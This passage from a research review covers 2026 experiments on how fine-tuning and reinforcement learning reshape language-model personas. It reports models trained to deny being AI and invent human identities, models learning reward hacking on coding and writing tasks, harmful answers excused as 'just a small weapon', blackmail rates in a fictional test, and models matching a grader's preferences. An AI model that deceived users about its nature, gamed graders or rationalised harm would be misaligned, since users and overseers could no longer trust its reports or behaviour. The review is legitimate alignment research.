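Both models were warm by default. Empathy was natural in both, as were patience and gentleness towards schoolchildren. Dominance depended on the task. Directiveness, the habit of giving patients instructions instead of exploring the problem with them, was not natural in either model, but autonomy and goal-directedness were natural in both when the questions were about working as an agent. An overall dominance score would average over this difference.

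The two models differed most in general personality. Qwen3-8B had few strong defaults and many traits that steering could raise, whereas gpt-oss-20b had more traits at both extremes. If traits that are easier to steer are also easier to train, the same supervisor would reshape Qwen's personality more easily. Zeng and colleagues did not test that, and their two models also differ in size, maker and earlier training.

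Small gains on natural traits are weak evidence that those traits are fixed. A model that scores 85 for empathy can gain only 15 points, however flexible it is. A better test would push the trait down, which the study did not do systematically. Both models could be steered towards impoliteness despite their warm defaults, and Qwen's impoliteness score rose by about 41 points.

A refusal to show a trait does not prove that the trait is missing either. gpt-oss-20b refused to write the evil examples needed to extract a vector, so Zeng and colleagues extracted one from a version that someone else had fine-tuned to be less scrupulous, then added it to the original. The original model's evil score reached about 62 out of 100, though scores varied a lot between replies. Some replies still ended in refusal because the model identified in its written reasoning where the reply was heading and changed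 direction.

The scores have a weakness of the kind described earlier, because gpt-oss-20b judged both models, including itself. The researchers compared its scores with GPT-4.1-mini's on replies from a third model and found similar patterns for three traits, which did not include empathy or assertiveness.

### Training away an identity without supplying another

A starting model's contribution is clearest when training rewards the model for dropping a trait but doesn't specify a replacement. The forum experiment mentioned earlier, which trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to stop identifying as an AI, comes close to this. Each model answered about 200 questions about its identity, and GPT-5.4-mini scored the answers. Avoiding references to being an AI made up 60% of the reward. How engaging the answer was and how coherent an identity it presented made up 20% each.

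Mistral's persona was nearly always a Catholic woman, usually an American immigrant or the child of immigrants. She was often named Maria, though higher sampling temperatures also produced Jennifer, Sarah and Roxana. Llama's personas varied more, but most were outdoorsy, working-class Americans, and its answers about an ordinary day consistently described the life of a park ranger called Emily. When the models were asked what they were if not human, Mistral's answer was always a house cat, while Llama's answers were various wild animals.

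We would expect this if the starting model determines whatever the reward leaves open. The two models had the same judge and the same kind of training, and nothing in the reward mentioned religion or national parks. However, the answers came from only one training run per model, and another run of Mistral might have produced a persona with a different religion and job.

People who commented on the experiment also doubted that the reward was neutral. One pointed out that the models had learned to write replies that GPT-5.4-mini rated as engaging, coherent and unlike an AI's, and that this standard may favour vivid life stories. This commenter suggested a pass or fail score for coherent answers that did not claim to be an AI. The experimenter agreed that the engagement score probably helped make the replies autobiographical, but said that without it the models had settled into flat denials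 and evasions. So the supervisor apparently encouraged the models to have a biography, and the starting models supplied most of its contents. Other commenters wanted to see the experiment on larger models, which might have more difficulty sustaining the claim to be a park ranger or a cat.

The new identities affected the models' political answers as well as their life stories. On 35 political and social questions, both models answered directly where the originals had hedged, and they moved towards progressive positions on most topics. Stating opinions directly is one part of dominance, so removing the AI identity may have made the models more dominant even though training didn't reward political opinions. The engagement score could have had the same effect by discouraging evasive answers.

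### Which characters a model learns from

An initial persona can also affect what a model learns from a supervisor's text. In the *Story Imprinting* experiment described earlier, each training set had 4,000 stories about helpful characters and 4,000 about a contrasting kind, such as dismissive characters. A helpful character might start talking about bees when told not to do something, while a dismissive one talked about crows. The researchers also trained models with the two habits swapped, in case one was easier to learn.

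When told in a chat not to do something, the trained model, Kimi-K2.6, showed the helpful character's habit in about 50% of its answers and the dismissive character's in about 10%. The difference was smaller when both characters were polite and differed only in their roles. The model then showed the habit of the character who gave help about 30% of the time and that of the character who asked for help about 20% of the time.

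However, the model had learned both habits, since a prompt that changed its persona could reverse the result. The persona therefore seems to affect which habits the model shows more than which habits it learns. For example, a friendly assistant trained on novels full of rude characters might change little at first, then show those characters' habits whenever a prompt makes it curt.

Resemblance can be subtle. In another experiment with GPT-4.1, the characters differed only in the universities named on their mugs, sweatshirts and diplomas. The model showed the habit of characters from elite universities 50% of the time and the other characters' habit 22% of the time, although nobody had trained it to think of itself as a graduate of any university.

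The assistant can also pick up a character's attitudes, even ones the character never states. *Story Imprinting* describes stories in which helpers gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggested pleasure or reluctance. After training on neutral stories, Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over a request for emotional support 43% of the time. Stories about helpers who enjoyed spreadsheets and disliked giving emotional support raised this to 66%, and stories with the opposite pattern lowered it to 16%. A supervisor that writes about kind people who find kindness tiresome could therefore produce an assistant that is kind when asked but prefers other work.

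These results don't fit well with the persona selection model. The stories were about people, so they gave no direct evidence about what the Assistant is like, and pretraining probably didn't supply a character who brings up bees when someone says "don't". The researchers suggest that the model matches its internal state in a conversation to similar states in the stories. If so, training can add an arbitrary new habit to an existing kind of character, rather than only select one.

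The experiment also doesn't show how a trained-in persona would filter a supervisor's text. The researchers used prompts to add the dismissive and sarcastic personas after training. They didn't start with a model trained to be dismissive and then give it the stories. The result largely held in a base model, DeepSeek-V3.1, but its personas also came from the prompt, which contained examples of them.

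### When a model supervises its own successors

The supervisors discussed so far brought something that the starting model lacked. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the supervisor brings nothing new. They gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, misanthropy, superstitious optimism or a mystical and effusive "bliss", and then trained each generation on text from the one before. A judge scored the trait in every generation on a scale of 1 to 100. A trait counted as amplified if its score in the fourth generation or later was at least 15 points higher than in the first trained model.

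In supervised fine-tuning, traits mostly persisted or faded. Each generation started from the original model, so a trait could pass on only through the training text. With 250 or 1,000 examples per generation, bliss stayed roughly constant, and in other runs with enough data it lasted at least 20 generations. This fits the earlier account of imitation. With less data, a student may not reach its teacher's level of the trait, and the next student may end up lower still.

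Amplification occurred in a few small runs, but it was fragile. Optimism grew when the first model learned from 24 examples and later models learned from 30 or 40. When the first model learned from 26 examples instead, optimism faded almost to nothing by the sixth generation.

The results were similar when base models wrote free-form documents instead of answers to users. Across four models and three traits, Roe and colleagues saw amplification in only 12 of 270 trials. They ran this version because future models will learn from web pages that earlier models wrote, though real pretraining is far larger and mixes in much other text.

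The results were different with DPO, where the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, as if users always liked the newest version better. Optimism and bliss often kept rising, in some runs to an extreme, when each generation continued from the previous one's weights. They mostly did not rise when each generation started again from the original model. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large set of examples, and the increase stopped after the second generation.

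The additive formula for reward and starting model suggests why. Suppose a model gives blissful replies 10% of the time, and each round of preferences adds 1 to the log-odds. If every round starts from the original model, the rate rises to 23% each time. If every round starts from the previous round's model and also uses it as the reference, the additions accumulate, and the rate reaches 86% after four rounds. The preferences are equally mild in both cases, but in the second, each round keeps the model close to the previous round's persona instead of the original one.

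Companies that keep updating a deployed model on fresh user ratings are in something like the second position, so a slight initial leaning could grow if users consistently favoured it. The experiment assumes they always would. But by the fourth generation, sentences in one amplified DPO run had become very short and the blissful models had begun to repeat themselves, so users might well stop favouring the trait before it reached its extreme.

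## When a trained-in character meets a supervisor that rewards the opposite

Some traits survive fine-tuning only because nothing in the training pushed against them. A harder test is to train a character into a model, then fine-tune the model with a second supervisor that rewards what the character forbids. If the character still shows in the final model, the starting model has a lasting influence of its own.

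The character could also slow training under the second supervisor without changing the final personality, as an initial persona can when there is no KL penalty. A single measurement partway through training isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

### Five rules and two opposing rewards

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) ran this test on gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. It used three constitutions that share five rules: be honest, refuse to cause harm, never try to cheat a test, favour America, and prefer six cheeses common in America to six European ones. The original model has neither of the last two preferences, so they make it easy to see whether the character has taken hold and whether it persists later. The constitutions differ in the reason they give for following the rules. One gives no reason, one tells the model that the rules bind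 it because its constitution assigns them, and one derives the other four rules from America's interests.

The researchers trained the character into the model in three stages. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing the rules in various settings. Next they had gpt-oss-20b answer questions with the constitution in its instructions, kept the answers that fitted the constitution, and trained the model on those answers without the instructions. Finally they ran 60 steps of GRPO, with a Claude model scoring answers against the constitution. The finished models almost always picked the listed cheese and the American company. The training worked less consistently elsewhere. On one set of coding tasks, the models still cheated about as often as the original, and their rate of lying on an honesty test had returned close to its starting level.

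The first opposing reward favoured harmful answers to requests with a particular cue and penalised harmful answers to requests without it. Over the first 60 training steps, the share of cued requests that the original gpt-oss-20b answered harmfully rose from 8% to 82%, while the character-trained models reached 60%. By step 120, they gave harmful answers to about as many cued requests as the original model did.

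The second opposing reward came from coding tasks that a model can pass by cheating (reward hacking). On a set of coding problems with no honest solution, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to cheat on these problems, despite their rule about evaluations.

Khursheed and colleagues then tried rewarding the models for following the constitution at the same time. In the first experiment, they replaced an ordinary helpfulness reward with the constitution score on some requests without the cue, and the character-trained models reached 65% after 120 steps. In the coding experiment, they used about a quarter of each training step for questions about the constitution, and the models did not cheat any less.

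### Slower learning or a different end point

The simplest reading of the first experiment is that the character slowed the learning and changed little else. In the two-reply model of GRPO from earlier in the report, a small difference in starting rates is enough to produce a large temporary gap. If one model goes from 8% to 82% in 60 steps, a model that starts at 4.6% under the same reward will reach 60% in the same time. After 120 steps the first is at 98% and the second at 97%, so the 22-point gap at step 60 would have been real but a poor guide to the final models.

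The character-trained models seem to have learned faster than the formula predicts. Khursheed and colleagues report that these models did not answer such requests before the opposing training, so they probably started below 4.6%. If they started at 1%, the formula would put them at only 3% after 60 steps. The formula ignores that models resist some requests more strongly than others, and that learning to answer the easiest ones may spread to the rest.

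A control experiment further weakens the case for resistance. The researchers also gave the model a character without the rule against harm, and this slowed the learning about as much as the full character did. So the delay came from something else in the procedure, not from the trait that the reward opposed. Without this control, the rule would have seemed to cause the delay.

The 65% figure is harder to interpret because it could be either a lower plateau or a point in a slower rise, and only a longer run would show which. The constitution judge was also at a disadvantage, because it didn't score the requests where harmful answers were rewarded, so its influence had to spread to them from the requests it did score.

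The effect of continued rewards for good conduct is clearer in small artificial networks. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), networks first learned rules of conduct and then trained in an environment that rewarded only finishing the task. One kind of network went from breaking the rules less than 0.7% of the time to breaking them 99.9% of the time, and passed 99% within five encounters with each situation. The good conduct survived when the training also replayed all the earlier experience. Replay repeats the situations in which the network learned to behave, whereas the constitution questions were short conversations that had little in common with coding tasks. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that longer, task-like constitution training, or more of it, might have worked better.

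The same networks can also retain bad behavior learned early. After 2,000 rounds of task-only training, then 20,000 rounds of training in good conduct, networks with full replay still broke the rules about 10% of the time. That is close to the early rounds' share of the total, 2,000 out of 22,000. A language model probably wouldn't match the proportion so closely, but the example shows that an initial persona can persist simply because old experience remains in the training data.

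Colognese and Ward (2026) varied the initial character more directly, in an experiment that Khursheed and colleagues describe. They used supervised fine-tuning to give models a character that favoured cheating, opposed it or was neutral about it, then gave them all the same reward for cheating. Some of the models with an anti-cheating character still learned to cheat, and their reasoning contained more justifications for it. Colognese and Ward nevertheless conclude in the title of their post that character training can mitigate reward hacking, a more favourable conclusion than that of the coding experiment above. Differences in setup could explain this, since Colognese and Ward trained a single trait that directly concerned cheating, while Khursheed and colleagues spread their training over five rules and tested models in longer coding tasks.

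### What the opposing reward left alone

The character persisted better in behavior that the second supervisor did not reward. After training on the coding tasks, the character-trained models still gamed a set of short writing tasks about half as often as gpt-oss-20b did after the same training. One of these tasks is to write a thank-you note, with a mention that the score depends on counting phrases such as "grateful". The character-trained models had already gamed the writing tasks less before the coding training, so the difference predated that training and lasted through it.

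Training on harmful answers made the original model lie more on the honesty test but hardly changed how often the character-trained models lied. The model whose constitution simply assigned the rules did lie more after training on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. But ordinary bug-fixing tasks that nobody had designed to be hackable also increased lying, so the reward for cheating may not have been responsible.

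Of the two marker preferences, the taste in cheese mostly survived, while the preference for America often eroded. This happened whether or not the later reward opposed the constitution, and even when a judge still rewarded it, so a trait can evidently fade without anyone training against it. It isn't clear why one arbitrary preference lasted better than the other. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and this would be a good case to try it on.

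The reasons in the constitutions made little difference. All three versions gave harmful answers at similar rates after the opposing training, and neither of the two that went through the coding tasks clearly cheated less than the other. But each constitution had only one character-training run, so a modest benefit from a good reason could have gone unnoticed.

In 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models first reasoned that the rules did not apply, for instance because the object was "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. The character-trained models had therefore not forgotten the rules, but putting the constitution back into their instructions did not restore their refusals. They might well have still answered a questionnaire about their principles in line with the trained character.

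In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found a similar pattern with a different kind of opposing training. They ran reinforcement learning in which 5% of the data rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They then fine-tuned this model, and one that had not been through the reinforcement learning, to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The table shows how far each model's scores fell.

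| Evaluation | Model without the reinforcement learning | Model trained on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and values | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's written rules | −0.27 | −0.16 |

On the two medical tests, where the fine-tuning directly taught worse answers, the model with the earlier training lost 80% as much as the other model. On the remaining three tests, it lost 28% as much. The earlier training did little to protect the medical answers that the fine-tuning targeted, but it substantially limited the damage on the other tests.

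This comparison can't show that the beneficial traits were what helped, because the comparison model came from before the reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of any reinforcement learning might entrench existing behaviour. Khursheed and colleagues cite it as a comparison between models with equal computation, but Jagadeesh and colleagues matched computation only in other experiments. In their matched test of harmful persona prompts, the trait training roughly halved the damage from a prompt that asked for bad medical guidance. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the resistance to such prompts on gpt-oss-20b but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for newer models, which also had less room to improve.

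### When the later reward agrees with the trait or ignores it

Reports that character training lasts often come from experiments in which the later supervisor rewarded the same character. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude models on documents about Anthropic's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. With enough of this material, a model's rate of blackmail in a fictional test fell from 65% to 19%. The researchers then put four versions of a small Claude model through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmlessness, and the three that had already trained on the constitution documents kept their lead over the fourth.

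In the additive formula, the starting model and the reward had the same sign here. The result shows that the benefits of the two stages add up, which is useful to a developer, but it doesn't show whether the character would withstand a reward that opposed it. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that encourages cheating.

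In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), the later reward did not depend on the trait. Midtraining is further training on documents after pretraining and before the model learns to be an assistant. At this stage, the researchers gave one copy of a model about 340 million tokens of text on AIs that behave well and another copy the same amount on AIs that behave badly. The text came from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They then trained both copies, and a third without the extra text, on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

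On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the three copies still ranked in the expected order. The good and bad copies scored about the same on most tests of ordinary conversation, though the bad copy, which had been trained on documents about badly behaved AIs, did better on one. On tests where the model acted as an agent, the average scores did not differ significantly.

OpenAI describes the effect as tending to disappear during reasoning training, but the results could also reflect a failure to generalise. The effect was clearest on the questions closest to the documents, and there it largely lasted through the reinforcement learning. In the agent tests, it may never have appeared at all. Reading about well-behaved AIs might have taught the model only which answers to choose in a quiz. Telling these explanations apart requires running every test both before and after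 the later training.

*Alignment Pretraining* cites earlier work to support the idea that language models resist further training and drift back towards the tendencies they learned in pretraining, which it calls alignment elasticity. The fading preference for America would fit this idea, but the surviving preference for certain cheeses fits less well, since pretraining is unlikely to have favoured that particular list.

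### A few examples against a large prior

A supervisor can need very little opposition to override a trained-in character. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a job in which a model chooses which of five ships to send on a trading run. They first trained one model on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and another on text about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both models then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which the same ship satisfied the charter and maximised profit. When the two motives later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. At this stage the examples had not opposed either character, and the initial character largely decided what each model did when the motives conflicted.

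The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13% in the first model, and profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46% in the second. In the persona selection formula from the previous section, examples that fit both motives don't change the relative odds of the two, so only the 164 conflicting examples provided evidence about motive. A fall from 90% to 13% is a shift of 4.1 in log-odds. To produce that shift, each of the 164 examples needs to be only about 2.5% more probable under profit-seeking than under the charter.

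By that reasoning, it is surprising that any of the charter survived. A choice that breaks the charter for profit should be many times as probable under profit-seeking as under the charter, so 164 such choices should have left none of the charter. The shifts were also asymmetric, with the profit-seeking model moving by only 2.6 in log-odds. Either the profit motive was easier to keep, or the charter, with its seven clauses, was harder to learn from a few examples.

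Baines and colleagues found that reinforcement learning weakened the charter's influence on a Gemma model even when following the charter and seeking profit earned the same reward. After imitation training, the charter text raised charter-following by 34% compared with a model that had not read it. After GRPO without written reasoning, the difference was only 8%, and every version leaned towards profit. When the model was allowed to reason first, it sometimes quoted phrases from the charter and then picked the profitable ship. The imitation-trained model with the 2% of conflicting examples also kept endorsing the charter about as much as before when asked about its principles in conversation.

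These models were trained mostly on text about their character, while Khursheed and colleagues' models were also trained to act in character under a judge. That additional training might make a character harder to change, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

The length of the later training matters in every one of these cases. A report on the first 60 steps of Khursheed and colleagues' experiment would have been about partial persistence, and a report on all 120 would not. Long training may also change what a model responds to. OpenAI examined several stages of a reinforcement learning run for its o3 model. At each stage the researchers trained two copies on documents about the preferences of the grader and of a second authority that wanted the opposite. In one copy's documents the grader liked a certain feature $f$ of coding style, and in the other's it disliked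 it. They measured

$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader likes } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader dislikes } f).$$

If the feature appears in 70% of the first copy's answers and 40% of the second's, the gap is 30 points. The model's answers increasingly matched the grader's preference as the run went on. After enough of this training, a warm assistant could turn cold just from learning that its grader preferred coldness, before it had received any reward for a cold answer.

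### From rules to warmth and dominance

Warmth is probably easier to train away than rules about harm and cheating. A model either gives a harmful answer or it doesn't, and the character-trained models gave almost none at the start, so the supervisor had little to reward. Warmth comes in degrees, so a supervisor that prefers cold answers would find some colder than others and could reward those from the first step.

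The loss might also spread further. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) distinguishes the statement "I am risk-averse", which is evidence about a character, from a rule of the form "Whenever X, I do Y", which is tied to a situation. The reward for harmful answers taught something like a rule, because it applied only when the cue was present. A judge that preferred cold replies to every kind of message would be giving evidence about the character. In the experiments above, the parts of a character that survived were those the new reward did not affect, and a judge of general manner would affect nearly all of them.

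A supervisor that rewarded brusqueness only in programming tasks might leave the model warm in conversation, as the split-persona proposal suggests. Dominance seems especially likely to differ between settings in this way, since the two assistants that Zeng and colleagues tested were self-directed when working as agents but not directive with patients. Rewarding initiative in long tasks would not necessarily make a model bossy with someone who wants comfort.

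The nearest existing test of a warm model under a cold supervisor is the control in Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth study, which trained ordinary assistants on terse, emotionally flat replies. Ordinary assistants tend to be warm by default. But those models learned by imitating a teacher's text, which preserves less of the starting persona than training on a judge's scores does, and the detailed results cover their mistakes rather than how much warmth remained. The loving and sarcastic models that Maiya and colleagues released would be good starting points for a direct test. A judge could reward coldness in some kinds of conversation while the experimenter measured warmth and dominance in all of them, and training would have to continue until both measures levelled off. If warmth behaves like the rules did, the loving model should end up as cold as the others in the conversations the judge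 scores and keep some of its warmth elsewhere.
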